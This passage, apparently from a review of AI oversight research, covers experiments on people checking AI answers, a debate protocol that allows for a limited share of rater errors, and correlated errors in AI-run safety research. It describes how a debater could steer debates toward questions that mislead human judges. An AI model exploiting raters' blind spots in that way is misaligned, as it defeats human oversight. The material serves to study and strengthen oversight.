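Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a serious loss if human judgement is meant to catch them. The study's design partly caused this. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues also warn that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

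### Arguments for both sides

Psychologists have long known that people become less prone to confirmation bias when they deliberately consider the opposite view. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar would help people who check an AI system's answers. Its two experiments used two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about these subjects. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

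The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the preliminary experiment in full. For each of four questions, 192 people gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before the discussion.

People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the discussion, but they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't significant. But when the AI was wrong, those who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question that the AI got wrong, so it needs repeating.

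Reading both arguments seems to have made people more cautious about the AI in general. On average, they moved towards its answer by 1.07 log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% instead of 83%. There was no sign that they got better at adjusting their trust to whether the AI was right.

Their stated probabilities were also less accurate overall by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This can happen even when caution helps with the AI's mistakes. Suppose one person always gives the AI's answer a 75% probability of being right and another always gives it 60%. If the AI is right on three questions out of four, their Brier scores are 0.19 and 0.21, so the cautious person does worse. On the AI's wrong answers alone, the cautious person does better, with 0.36 against 0.56. A developer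 who mainly wants raters to catch mistakes might accept the lower overall accuracy.

In many of the 72 cases where someone answered correctly even though the AI's original answer was wrong, they had got the AI to contradict itself. In 20 others, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions will work less well on models that make consistent mistakes.

#### Twenty minutes of research per question

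The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

The list did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74% (p = 0.19). In the first wave, which had 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, where people earned $15 for each correct answer, but that wave was smaller and had different instructions. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in its lists would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

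Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, though finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident.

Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 83% after finding no contradiction and drop to 27% after finding one. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 60%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. This isn't proof, because GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and the sources people found on those may have been unusually misleading.

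Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the results raise the possibility that some people would judge better without the AI.

#### Whether debiasing techniques transfer

These results don't justify assuming that a debiasing technique from psychology will work on raters. Considering both sides made people less deferential but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Teaching natural frequencies worked much better, but on medical problems with a definite answer. A developer should test a technique on the rating task itself and measure accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, because the average can hide a loss in one of them.

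People working with a model can be more accurate on average without detecting its mistakes. In an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right after longer exchanges. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises accuracy as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

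### Allowing for a limited share of errors

Even if developers can't prevent raters' systematic errors, they may be able to limit the damage without identifying the errors. One proposal does this for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person judges. A question such as whether a large program is safe is too big for one person to answer. In principle, someone could split it into many small questions, have people answer each one, and combine the answers. That would take far too long, so the debaters concentrate on the small questions that matter to their disagreement.

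If people are systematically wrong about a question, the argument has to reach its conclusion by way of other questions. The proposal enforces this as follows:

1. The developer assumes that people's answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of the questions in some specified collection. Nobody needs to know which ones.
2. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her.
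3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the collection.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds anyway.

The procedure works because Bob could mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and replace the answers with the correct ones. If Alice's claim is false, this should defeat her. A claim that survives every choice Bob could make is therefore true, as long as the assumption about ε holds, both debaters argue as well as possible, and the original procedure works when all the answers are correct.

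Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can replace two answers. If Alice's claim depends on a single judgement, Bob replaces it and wins. If it needs only a majority of five separate lines of evidence, Bob can overturn two, but the other three still support her. The rule rewards arguments that don't depend on any small set of human judgements.

It also rejects some true claims. If only two of the 1,000 questions are relevant to the claim, Bob can replace both answers and Alice can't win, however good her evidence is. This could easily happen with a narrow question, because very few answers in the collection may be relevant to it.

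Bob's rule would usually be too large to write down, since it has to cover every question that might come up. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and ask it whether to reject each question. Resetting the copy before each question stops it from changing its policy in response to earlier ones. The developer can then ask it random questions from the collection and check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy still has to plan for the whole debate in advance, which may be very hard. So far the proposal is theoretical, with no experiment showing that AI systems can play these roles well.

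#### Choosing and measuring ε

The meaning of ε depends on which questions it is defined over. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but a debater who learns which questions mislead them could steer every debate towards that 1%, and people could then be wrong nearly all the time. The developer can instead define ε over the questions that arise in debates between trained systems. These questions are easy to collect, but a low error rate on ordinary questions would not be evidence of a low error rate on them.

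One objection is that measuring ε requires knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. Even with an answer key, the test would have to be fairly large. If people answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the developer could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

One suggestion is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. This would reveal hasty mistakes, but not errors that the experts share. Another is to raise ε, the share of errors the procedure allows for, until the procedure stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This would find the largest workable ε, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

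### Errors with a common cause

Human judges would also have to decide how strongly different pieces of evidence support one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this is especially difficult when AI systems research whether their successors are safe. Someone has to combine many results into an overall estimate of the risk, and that estimate can be badly wrong even if each result is correct within its stated uncertainty.

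Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is. Each test can still miss 10% of the time overall, but all three miss the system together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding more tests based on the same assumption can't bring this below 5%.

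The paper gives several reasons to expect such connections. Human researchers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. AI researchers may also be copies of the same model, so their mistakes could be more alike than those of different people. AI researchers could also produce far more studies than people do, which would make the connections harder to find. These arguments are about future research programmes and don't measure how often such mistakes occur.

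The debate rule offers some protection because Bob can choose the worst set of answers to replace, including answers that are all wrong for the same reason. But it works only while the total error stays within ε, and a common cause can affect a large share of the answers at once. If people trust confident explanations, they may be wrong on every question where a false explanation sounds confident. According to the paper, existing forms of debate probably can't solve the problem, since they have no good method for combining correlated evidence. In the example with five lines of evidence, Alice would also have to convince a person that a majority of them is enough, and that person could easily overlook an assumption that all five share.
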